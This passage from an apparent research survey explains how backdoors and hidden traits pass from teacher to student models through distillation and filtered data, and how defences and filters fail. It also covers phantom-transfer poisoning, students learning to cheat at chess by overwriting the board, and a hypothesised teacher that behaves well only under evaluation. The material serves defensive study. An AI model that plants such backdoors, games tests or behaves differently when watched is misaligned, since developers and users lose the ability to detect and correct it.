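Sumit, Rahman and colleagues ran this missing check in *Inherited or Learned?* (2026). Their planted behaviour was also a fixed refusal, and the trigger was a two-letter string. They measured selectivity, the refusal rate with the trigger minus the average rate with six other two-letter strings. Unlike Mansurov and colleagues, they included the trigger in 150 of the 3,000 training prompts (5%).

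Text alone can pass on the backdoor once triggered prompts are in the dataset, because the teacher answers them with the planted refusal and the student copies it. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, Qwen students trained only on the teacher's text refused 62% of the time, compared with 95% for those that also got its probabilities. A reviewer who read the dataset could notice 150 identical refusals of ordinary requests.

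Sumit and colleagues also trained students without any teacher, on human-written answers plus the planted refusal for the same 150 prompts. The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor and refused on 87% to 93% of triggered prompts, so the teacher added little in those families. The Qwen student refused on only about 10%. The text-only Qwen student had seen the same 150 refusals but refused on 62%, so the difference must come from the other 2,850 answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a student fits text from its own model family more easily, which leaves it more capacity for the few poisoned examples.

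The student's backdoor may also differ from the teacher's. The Qwen teachers refused on 99.5% of prompts with the trigger at the end and on 99.0% with another string there, so they were reacting to any odd ending. Their students refused on 95.0% and 43.7%, which means their backdoor was more specific to the trigger. With the trigger at a random place in the prompt, the Gemma backdoor became broader, and refusals on the wrong strings rose from 14% in the teachers to 26% in the students. The Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a prompt, but if it had been at the end in training, their students responded to it only there. An auditor who finds a trigger in the teacher and tries it in only one position could wrongly conclude that the student has no backdoor.

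### On-policy distillation

With on-policy distillation, the dataset contains only prompts, so the developer has no planted answers to review. Fu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor still passes from teacher to student. Their teachers answered harmful requests when the prompt contained a particular uncommon word, placed naturally in the sentence. The researchers put this trigger word in 2% of the prompts and trained the same student model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, for the same amount with every method.

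| Method | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Conditional gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence distillation | 56.7 ± 10.4% | 6.7 ± 2.9% | 50.0 ± 13.2 |
| Logit distillation | 61.7 ± 7.6% | 8.3 ± 2.9% | 53.3 ± 5.8 |
| Reverse KL on the teacher's text | 53.3 ± 2.9% | 16.7 ± 12.6% | 36.7 ± 10.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 89.2 ± 8.8% | 15.8 ± 13.8% | 73.3 ± 11.8 |

The last two methods use the same loss but differ in where the text comes from, and the gap doubles from one to the other, so the student's own text seems to account for the difference. The success rates of the other three methods are too close to tell apart given the error bars. All four rows come from one pair of small models, and the on-policy student's false trigger rate is very uncertain.

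The effect of on-policy distillation appeared across four teacher-student pairs, the largest with a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. The attack succeeded in 31.7% to 71.7% of attempts when only 0.5% of prompts contained the trigger. Backdoors that flipped the label of a film review or made the model write like a pirate also passed from teacher to student. Fu and colleagues haven't tested larger models or long conversations.

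Fu and colleagues deleted all harmful student answers before the teacher scored the rest, and the backdoor still passed to the student. Its transfer depended in a similar way on how many prompts contained the trigger. The teacher's probabilities on harmless text were enough to pass on the backdoor, so the student did not need to write something harmful by chance and have the teacher reward it.

They then altered those probabilities directly. For each triggered prompt they made a clean twin with the same meaning, and split the teacher's log probabilities into a shared part $M$ and a difference $\Delta$:

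$$\log p^{\text{clean}} = M + \Delta, \qquad \log p^{\text{trig}} = M - \Delta$$

Removing $\Delta$ and using the shared part for both prompts reduced the conditional gap to nearly zero. Keeping the size of $\Delta$ but swapping its direction in half of the pairs shrank the gap and in some settings made it negative. The student needs a difference that points the same way whenever the trigger is present.

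The mathematics also suggests why transfer can start slowly. Let $\delta(v) = \log\big(p^{\text{trig}}(v)/p^{\text{clean}}(v)\big)$ be the amount by which the trigger raises the teacher's support for token $v$, and $q(v)$ the student's current probability for it. The trigger changes the training push on that token's logit in proportion to

$$q(v)\Big[\delta(v) - \sum_u q(u)\,\delta(u)\Big]$$

Suppose an answer can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and the trigger raises the teacher's probability of "Sure" from 0.02 to 0.9. The extra push towards "Sure" grows about 13-fold, from 0.12 to 1.52, as the student's own probability of that word rises from 0.02 to 0.5.

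### Safety training with a backdoored teacher

Developers also use on-policy distillation to make models safer, by having a well-behaved teacher score the student's answers to harmful requests. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) built Qwen teachers that refused harmful requests more reliably than the original models but answered them when the trigger was present. They trained students on 1,000 clean prompts plus a small number of triggered ones.

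A developer who ran an ordinary safety test, without the trigger, would be pleased with the teacher. With 30 triggered prompts, a 3-billion-parameter student's rate of harmful answers fell from 33.0% to 3.5% on requests without the trigger, but was 66.1% on requests with it. For a 7-billion-parameter student, the rate without the trigger fell from 16.5% to 0.1%, and the rate with it was 49.7%. These rates may overstate the harm, because a classifier decided which answers were harmful. In two published examples of triggered answers, the student treated the trigger as an acronym and gave mostly absurd advice.

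Backdoors passed less easily from a larger teacher to a smaller student. With 30 triggered prompts the rate stayed below 1%, but with 100 it was between 52% and 98%, depending on the pair. The rate did not always rise with more triggered prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, it was 82.7% with 50 and 66.9% with 70, so moderate differences between single settings mean little.

Longer training made up for fewer triggered prompts. With only ten triggered prompts, the 3-billion-parameter student showed almost no backdoor after eight passes through the data, but its triggered rate reached about 67% after 16. The number of passes mattered even when the total number of encounters with the trigger was the same. At 120 encounters, ten triggered prompts over 12 passes gave a rate of 44.7%, while 30 over four passes gave 2.2%. Luo and colleagues found that the backdoor appeared as the student's predictions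 on triggered prompts came to agree with the teacher's. This fits the slow start in the formula above, and it means a clean result early in training is weak evidence that the backdoor won't appear later.

### Defences on the teacher's supervision

Luo and colleagues tried to slow this process down. On-policy distillation often scores only part of the vocabulary at each step, either the few tokens the student considers most probable or just the one it wrote. Scoring only the written token delayed the backdoor in most settings. Their Lazy Defense goes further and caps the teacher's feedback on that token:

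$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\big(\log p(y_t) - \log q(y_t),\; -\tau,\; \tau\big)$$

A developer can apply the cap without knowing the trigger. For a 1.5-billion-parameter student with 50 triggered prompts, the triggered rate after 16 passes was 20.2% with the cap, compared with 80.4% when only the written token was scored and 96.1% when the 16 most probable tokens were scored. But in the 3-billion-parameter pair, the rate after 12 passes was between 67% and 71% with all three methods. The cap only delays the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the delay has ended.

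Fu and colleagues instead try to detect and remove the suspicious difference. Their method, Difference Gated Distillation, replaces an uncommon word in the prompt with a synonym and computes the teacher's probabilities for both versions. Where the two differ by more than a threshold, the student learns from the rewritten version. This cut the attack success rate from 89.2% to 15.0% and the conditional gap to 10.0 points. An older method, ONION, left a higher success rate of 30.8% but a slightly smaller gap of 9.2 points, so the new method is safer overall but not clearly better at breaking the link between the trigger and the attack.

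The method's recommended setting also makes the model worse at following instructions. The model scored 71.3% on a test of this ability, compared with 78.1% under a looser threshold that allowed 40.0% attack success. A more serious limit is that the method skips common words when it looks for possible triggers. De Muri and colleagues' triggers consist of common words, so the method would probably miss them. A trigger based on the length of the input, as in *MetaBackdoor*, has no word for the method to replace.

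### What passes through which supervision

A student can pick up broad changes to its teacher from the teacher's text alone, and the ARC-Challenge results suggest that the text need not be about the affected subject. The evidence is more mixed for conditional behaviour, which appears only when a trigger is present. Students learned it from text when the training data included triggered prompts, but the planted answers were then in the data and could be found. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities learned it from prompts that contained only parts of the trigger, with nothing suspicious in the text. On-policy distillation transferred it most strongly in the one direct comparison, though both studies of that method put the whole trigger in some of the prompts.

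A developer who doesn't fully trust the teacher can therefore reduce the risk of a backdoor by writing the prompts independently, collecting only the teacher's text and not its probabilities, and reviewing the answers. Using only text gives up the extra information that makes probabilities useful for ordinary learning. These precautions also do little against a trait that affects all of the teacher's output, because no particular answer needs to look wrong.

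## Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through outputs that have no meaningful connection to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student on lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. They named this kind of transfer subliminal learning. Reviewing the teacher's outputs doesn't help in such cases, because nothing in them looks wrong.

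In ordinary imitation, by contrast, the trait is visible in the training data. A student trained on a thousand rude answers will be rude, and anyone who reads the answers can see why. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to a dataset to produce a chosen behaviour. A developer can cause subliminal learning by accident, but an attacker could also use it to poison data. Researchers disagree about whether one such attack, phantom transfer, counts as subliminal learning, because readers can often find faint traces of the trait in the attack's data.

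### Owls in lists of numbers

In the main experiment, the teacher was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a system prompt that gave it a favourite animal or tree. The teacher continued short lists of numbers, and Cloud and colleagues discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in a strict format. They then fine-tuned the same base model, without the system prompt, on the remaining lists.

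The student named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the peer-reviewed version of the study. A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same one 12% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't create the preference by itself. Training on code written by the teacher had a similar effect.

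Misalignment, here a general tendency to give harmful answers, passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from a misaligned teacher's lists, but the student still became misaligned. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless. That student also became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers didn't.

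To check whether the filters had missed anything, the researchers asked language models to classify the data, put the examples in models' context windows to see whether the models would pick up the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably detected the trait.

The best evidence that the numbers had no general meaning comes from tests with different student models. Data from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which should also have acquired it if the lists had contained a code for "owl" that any model could read. Transfer between different GPT models mostly failed too. It worked between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think came from the same earlier checkpoint (a saved stage of training). The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals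 in data*, therefore limits the claim to teachers and students whose base models are the same or "behaviourally matched".

### One step of imitation

A much smaller network shows how this can happen. A classifier of handwritten digits normally has ten outputs, one per digit, but Cloud and colleagues added auxiliary outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student and teacher started from the same weights. The student learned to imitate only the teacher's auxiliary outputs, on inputs that contained no handwritten digits, yet it still learned to classify digits.

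*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the digit outputs and auxiliary outputs depend on the same features in the layers below. When the teacher learns digits, these features change, which also changes its auxiliary outputs. A student that reproduces the change in the auxiliary outputs has to alter its own features in a similar way, and this changes its digit outputs too. The link weakens if there are far fewer auxiliary outputs than features.

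Cloud and colleagues proved a general theorem about this. Its core needs only a few lines. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the outputs of a network with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$. Teacher and student both start from $\theta_0$, and training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta_0$. The teacher's output is then approximately

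$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J\Delta$$

The student hasn't moved yet, so its output differs from the teacher's by $J\Delta$. If its loss is half the squared difference, the gradient is $-J^\top J\Delta$, and one step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student's weights by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

Multiplying this by the teacher's shift gives

$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

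A squared length can't be negative. So the step never points against the teacher's shift, whatever the input was.

To connect this with a trait, suppose the teacher got its shift from a small training step on a loss $L$ that is low when the model has the trait, so that $\Delta = -\varepsilon \nabla L$. The student's step changes $L$ by about

$$\nabla L \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2$$

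This is zero or negative. The student improves on the teacher's task without seeing it, or at worst stays where it was.

Suppose a teacher and a student model each have two weights and output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Both start with weights (0, 0), and training moves the teacher's to (0.1, 0.1). On the input (1, 0.5), the teacher gives 0.15 and the student 0. One training step toward the teacher's output, with a learning rate of 1, moves the student's weights to 0.15 × (1, 0.5) = (0.15, 0.075). On the input (0.2, 1), which the student has never seen, it now gives 0.105, close to the teacher's 0.12.

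This guarantee does not hold for a student with a different starting point. A student that starts at (0.3, −0.2) outputs 0.2 on the training input, where the target is 0.15, so one training step moves it to (0.25, −0.225). Its output on the unseen input then changes from −0.14 to −0.175, which is further from the teacher's 0.12.

A student model that learns from a language model is often trained only on sampled tokens rather than the teacher's probabilities. The average training update is the same either way, but sampling adds noise, so it takes many examples for a weak signal to stand out.

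### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem fixes the sign of the product but not its size. If the teacher's shift barely changes its output on the training input, $J\Delta$ is close to zero and the student learns almost nothing about the trait. In the two-weight model, the input (1, −1) gives 0 for both teacher and student, so the student's weights don't change.

In real models too, sharing starting weights with the teacher isn't enough for a student to pick up a trait strongly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) took checkpoints from different stages in the training of Pythia, a family of small open models, and started both a teacher and a student from each one. With early checkpoints, the student picked up the teacher's animal preference only weakly, even though the teacher had learned it almost perfectly. Transfer rose sharply at later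 checkpoints.

The student can also move the wrong way on a particular behaviour. On the input (−0.4, 0.6), the teacher in the example outputs 0.02, while the student outputs −0.015 after its step. The guarantee covers the overall direction of the weights and the loss that produced the teacher's shift, but not the student's answer to every question a tester might ask.

Distillation takes thousands of steps, and after the first one the student is no longer at $\theta_0$. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence from 100 runs of the digit experiment that the gradients stay aligned during longer training and that this alignment contributes to the transfer. This is an empirical finding about a small network and does not extend the proof. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a bigger shift in the teacher makes the teacher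 easier to tell apart from the starting model, but past some point the student can recover less of the shift.

The owl experiment falls outside the theorem in another way. The teacher got its preference from a system prompt, so it had the same weights as the student and $\Delta$ was zero. Any explanation of the experiment has to show how a prompt can act like a change in the weights.

### What carries the trait

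*It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, proposes an explanation based on the model's last layer. A language model computes the logit of token $i$ as $u_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's internal state and $u_i$ is that token's vector. There are tens of thousands of tokens, but $h$ has only a few thousand dimensions, so the vectors can't all be at right angles. If the prompt shifts $h$ by $\varepsilon u_{\text{owl}}$, the logit of "087" changes by $\varepsilon\, u_{087}\cdot u_{\text{owl}}$. When the dot product is positive, the logits of "owl" and "087" rise together, which the paper calls entanglement. An owl-loving teacher would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would also become more likely to name owls.

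They tested this without training. When they told a Qwen model to love the number 087, "owl" went from a probability of 1% to being among the model's five most likely answers about its favourite animal. Telling it to love 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in that animal's training data than in the training data for other animals.

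Entanglement can't be the whole explanation. Entangled numbers tend to have low probabilities, so Zur and colleagues restricted the teacher to tokens with a probability above 5%. This reduced the owl preference from 60% to about 28%, which is still a large effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Simon Schrodi and colleagues later excluded the entangled tokens altogether, and the preference still passed to the student.

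Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, the rare places where teachers with different preferences would continue a list differently. If a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats would write the same number, that number carries no information about which one wrote it. This locates the signal in the data, but it doesn't explain why learning a few unusual numbers should make a model prefer owls.

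Blank and colleagues explain the transfer as the student learning a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour towards a trait when added to its internal state. They measured the average shift that a system prompt about cats caused in the teacher's internal state, and called it $v_{\text{teacher}}$. They then measured the shift that training on the teacher's numbers caused in the student's internal state. The two shifts became increasingly similar in direction as training went on. For students trained on ordinary numbers, the similarity stayed near 0.1, where 1 means identical directions.

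They also removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, leaving the system prompt in place, and nearly all of the transfer disappeared. When they undid the learned shift in a trained student, it lost more than half of its preference. This is better evidence than the similarity alone, because removing a shift that merely accompanied the preference would have made little difference.

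The explanation also fills the gap in the theorem. Adding a constant vector to a layer has the same effect as changing that layer's bias, a weight added regardless of the input. So a prompt that acts like a steering vector also acts like a small change in the weights, which a student from the same base model can copy.

This explanation also accounts for why preferences for some animals don't transfer. In the Qwen model, adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't make the model name those animals, and students whose teachers preferred them didn't acquire the preference either. The explanation also suggests why the base model matters. A cat vector makes a model talk about cats, but it also has side effects specific to that model, such as slight changes in the numbers it generates. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the side effects, which do little to a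 model with a different internal layout.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared the explanations by how well each predicted transfer between 30 related traits, such as 30 colours. Across twelve settings, steering with the teacher's vector gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 with the actual transfer, while two measures based on entangled tokens gave −0.13 to 0.44, often close to zero. These results favour the steering-vector explanation, but they all come from Qwen2.5, and correlation can't settle the mechanism.

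The same experiments show that the student may not acquire exactly the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, compared with about 97% expected by chance if there were 30 candidate traits and no real transfer. The trait that gained most was often closely related to the teacher's, so a tester who asks only about emerald would underestimate the change.

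*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers another explanation, treating the teacher as practically a random network that scrambles its preference into numbers from which only a copy of the same network can recover it. This would explain why shuffling the numbers has destroyed the effect in some experiments. Working with Pythia, Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher began its lists with each number. The new lists had no meaningful order, yet they retained 40% to 92% of the transfer. In four models from another open family, OLMo, they retained only 5% to 36%. Evidently, models differ in how much of the signal lies in the choice of numbers and how much in their order.

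### Optimisers, adapters and the amount of data

Blank and colleagues also found that whether a preference is passed on depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the kind of optimiser most developers use, rescales each weight's change so that a few very large gradients don't dominate. Plain gradient descent fitted the numbers about as well as Adam but passed on no preference. Blank and colleagues traced this to a small share of the adapter's weights, whose large gradients outweighed the weak push along $v_{\text{teacher}}$. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows the push to be too small to notice.

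Full fine-tuning also failed to transfer the preference in all three models tested, while LoRA adapters acquired it. Two later studies show that this result depends on the amount of data and the learning rate, so developers who retrain whole models cannot rely on it for reassurance.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 different lists, however, the fully fine-tuned student and those with adapters of every rank they tried acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset was not a substitute for more lists, since the larger adapters showed less of the preference after 40 passes through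 10,000 lists than after two passes through 25,800.

Plain gradient descent also worked once the data was varied enough. With the same number of training steps, a student trained on 100,000 different lists acquired the preference, but one trained on 10,000 lists 30 times each didn't. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia using plain gradient descent with full fine-tuning.

Feng and colleagues think that small adapters and varied data both push the student towards simple solutions. A student with many free weights can memorise a small set of lists, but one that can't memorise them has to find a pattern that explains them all, and a general preference for cats may be the simplest. Their figures represent a favourable case for transfer, because they chose the learning rate that gave the strongest preference in each setting. But a developer who uses a small adapter to disturb the model as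 little as possible may unintentionally create the same favourable conditions.

### Skills and cheating at chess

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a short prompt can also produce. Nature Asia's release lists this among the original study's limitations. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested harder traits, mostly with a teacher and student from the same Qwen base model.

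To test a skill that the student couldn't already have, the researchers created a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. A Qwen teacher learned to predict the network's outputs from 50,000 examples. The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers removed digits and task-related words from this text and from the teacher's probabilities for it, then trained the student on those probabilities.

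They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The student reached 0.38 and the teacher 0.92. A straight-line formula fitted directly to the 50,000 examples scored 0.27, so the student had learned something about how the network departs from a straight line. A student given only the teacher's text scored 0.00, but it did learn to reply with four numbers every time, which the original model did on 0.1% of questions.

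Text alone strengthened a skill the model already had. After training on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters, a student counted correctly 44.1% of the time, up from 27.3%. Restricting both models' adapters to the attention mechanism raised the student's accuracy to 59.8%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions scored 26.6%.

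A single steering vector doesn't fully capture these skills. The researchers optimised a vector directly for the random-network task, and it scored 0.39, as good as the student. When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's score fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. In letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8% accuracy but failed completely on counts higher than those in training. The better student still got 11.1% of those right. Blank and colleagues' account may therefore cover simple preferences but miss part of what passes in these cases. They don't claim it covers everything, since their vectors failed to reproduce the full effect even for the cat preference.

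The chess experiment is the closest to a realistic safety problem. The teacher played in a test environment where the opponent is a chess engine and the only way to win is to cheat, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Dubiński and colleagues used a steering vector to make the teacher cheat, then trained students on its probabilities for 100,000 lists of numbers. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%, while the original model tried to cheat in 10.9%. Control students, whose teachers had no steering vector or a random one, cheated in at most 7.3%. Each student played only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher tried to cheat in at least half of them, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

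### Two backdoor experiments that seem to disagree

Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a backdoor. Their teachers answered in French when the prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. The students trained on the teachers' probabilities for number lists that contained no names or French. They answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and 0% of prompts with a male name or no name. The rate was 20.2% for female names that the teachers had never trained on, so the students had learned something about female names in general rather than a list of particular names.

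As the previous section described, Mansurov and colleagues found that a refusal backdoor barely passed through text. The two experiments differ in almost every way that matters for subliminal learning.

| | Mansurov and colleagues | Dubiński and colleagues, probabilities | Dubiński and colleagues, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 3,000 | About 90,000 | 4.5 million |
| Weights trained | All | Adapter on attention only | Rank-1 adapter on all layers |
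| Trigger | A word, number or set of words | A female name | A female name |
| Planted behaviour | Refusal | Answering in French | Answering in French |
| Highest rate with the trigger | 5.5% from text, 35.0% from probabilities | 23.5% on average | 17.0% |

The small amount of data is probably the main reason Mansurov and colleagues found no backdoor transfer. Their students trained on 3,000 lists three times, for a total of 9,000 training examples, while Dubiński and colleagues' text-only student first answered in French after about 3.4 million. Mansurov and colleagues also fine-tuned every weight, the setting in which Feng and colleagues saw almost no transfer from small datasets. A null result was expected under those conditions, and it doesn't show that text can't transmit a backdoor.

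The two sets of results with probabilities are closer than their headline findings suggest. Mansurov and colleagues' highest refusal rate for number lists was 35.0%, in the larger Gemma student with the trigger 86465. That student refused only 1.5% of prompts without the trigger. Most of their other students stayed below 16%.

Some of the difference may come from the backdoors. A model already has a concept of female names but not of an arbitrary string, so with names the student may only need to connect two things it knows. Dubiński and colleagues also strengthened the signal by keeping only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher. An attacker could do the same, but an ordinary developer would have no reason to. The effect was also unstable. Individual students trained on probabilities ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, and the text-only student fell from 17.0% to 8.5% by the end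 of training.

### Teachers and students from different families

Much of the evidence supports the view that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model. If so, a developer could avoid it by choosing a teacher from another family. When Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron on the Qwen letter-counting teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. The same model reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task, so it could learn the skill but didn't get it from the answers.

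Phantom transfer seemed to be the exception. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a liking for a subject such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, then had it answer ordinary instructions. A rule-based filter and a language model removed answers that referred to the subject. The researchers told the language model what the subject was and instructed it to flag even subtle signs. Student models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the liking, including students from other model families. The researchers' follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, adds that the method can plant backdoors.

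Later work by Arthur Conmy and by Helena Casademunt and colleagues found faint traces of the preference in this data, and people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the data. Feng and colleagues, who describe this work, find their own results consistent with it. Different model families share meaning, so such traces would explain why the transfer crosses between them. On this reading, phantom transfer is a very subtle form of ordinary imitation. It is then weaker evidence that traits can transfer without a shared base, but hardly less dangerous, because the filter had every advantage and still let the traces through.

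Number data can also carry traits between different models, though usually with little effect. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Tang and colleagues tested this more systematically, counting a run as a success if the student was more likely to name the animal than every control student was. With the same Pythia model as teacher and student, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among the successes. When the two models differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% succeeded, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

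These results refute the claim that transfer requires a shared starting point. The theorem shows only that a shared starting point is enough to push the student toward the teacher. Gains between models with different starting points are usually so small that using a different base model is still a useful precaution. But they are occasionally large, reaching 61.1 points between Pythia models, which is a reason not to rely on that precaution alone. Tang and colleagues used small models without chat training, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's language.

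Traits passed between different models more easily through on-policy distillation, even though the researchers removed references to the animal from the student's text. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Much of this wasn't subliminal in the strict sense, because the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, including those for words such as "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, deleting 43 animal names from the loss removed almost all of the transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, but some transfer remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

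### Does filtering make distillation safe?

The case for filtering is sound for most kinds of harmful content. Its premises are that a trait can pass only through content related to it, that a good filter removes that content, and that the student learns only from the filtered data. The student should therefore be free of the teacher's faults, and tests on the finished student will catch anything the filter missed.

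A teacher model can pass traits to a student through unrelated data when both have the same base. The number experiments show this directly, and the theorem gives a reason to expect more cases. When text passes between models with unrelated bases, traits generally need related content to transfer, with small exceptions. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, for example, was used to train Qwen and Llama models, so the risk there is mainly ordinary imitation. A company faces more risk when it uses one version of its model to write training data for another version from the same base.

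Even where the claim holds, the filter has to find everything related to the trait. Phantom transfer shows how difficult that is even when the filter is told what to look for. A developer worried about an unknown fault can't provide that instruction. Better filters may catch the traces that later readers found, but no reader has found comparable traces in the number lists.

Filtering the text also doesn't remove what the student learns from the teacher's token probabilities. Developers can filter those as well, but when Dubiński and colleagues deleted digits and task words from the teacher's distributions, the student still acquired part of the skill. In their backdoor experiment, they kept only tokens that occur in lists of numbers, and the student still learned the French behavior.

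Testing the finished student is a useful safeguard against traits that show up in ordinary use, but a weaker one against conditional traits such as backdoors. Cloud and colleagues point to a worse case, a teacher that behaves well only when it appears to be under evaluation. A student that acquired this disposition would pass the tests because it, too, would behave well during them. Nobody has shown this kind of transfer, and every result on complex traits so far comes from an artificial set-up in which the student acquired less of the trait than the teacher had.

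Filtering is still worth doing, because imitating bad examples harms a student model more reliably than anything in the number experiments. But the same filtered dataset can be harmless to one student and change another, depending on the student's base model, the size of its adapter and the amount of data. Judging the risk therefore requires information that isn't in the text, especially which base model the teacher came from and what its developer trained it to do.

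## Errors that build up without an attacker

AI systems can mislead one another even when every model works as intended and every operator is honest. When developers train new models on the output of earlier ones, small errors can accumulate from one generation to the next. Models that work side by side can also make the same mistake, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

### Model collapse

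Model collapse is a progressive loss of variety in models trained on earlier models' output. Several research teams warned of it in 2023, and *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is a prominent account of it, published in Nature. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases, or tails, of the original data. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Synthetic data, which models generate, can also carry hidden traits, but model collapse results mostly from what the data lacks.

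The main cause of these errors is sampling. A case that makes up one in 1,000 examples is absent from a random sample of 500 about 61% of the time. A model that learns only from that sample is unlikely to produce the case, so it will probably be missing from the next model's training data too. Shumailov and colleagues identify two other sources of error. A model may be too simple to represent the data, and training may fail to find the best fit even if the model could represent it.

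The loss of variety is easiest to calculate for a Gaussian, the bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance. Suppose someone draws $n$ samples from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_0^2$ and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. They then draw $n$ samples from the new Gaussian and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is on average slightly too small. After $t$ generations the expected variance is

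$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$, an average of about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations. About half of all chains keep less than 13%, and a few with unusually high variance raise the average. The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs slightly from it. After 100 generations, its expected squared distance from the starting point is about 63% of the original variance.

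Shumailov and colleagues' theorem instead estimates the variance by dividing by $n-1$ rather than $n$, which keeps the expected variance constant. Individual chains still eventually lose all their variance. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves only 99% of the original variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that averages over many chains are therefore a poor guide for language models, since a developer can afford to train only one.

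Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a continuation for each passage, fine-tuned the next generation on those continuations, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. The measured damage was milder than this example suggests, and models degraded only slightly when each generation's training included a random 10% of the original data. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and may also have reduced variety.

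### Keeping the real data

Shumailov and colleagues' theory assumes that each generation's output replaces all earlier data. In practice, earlier data remains available after a model is trained. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacement with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data plus everything its predecessors generated.

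They worked out the difference for linear regression. Let $C$ be the first model's expected error on new data. After $n$ generations the error is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = nC, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,C \approx 1.64\,C$$

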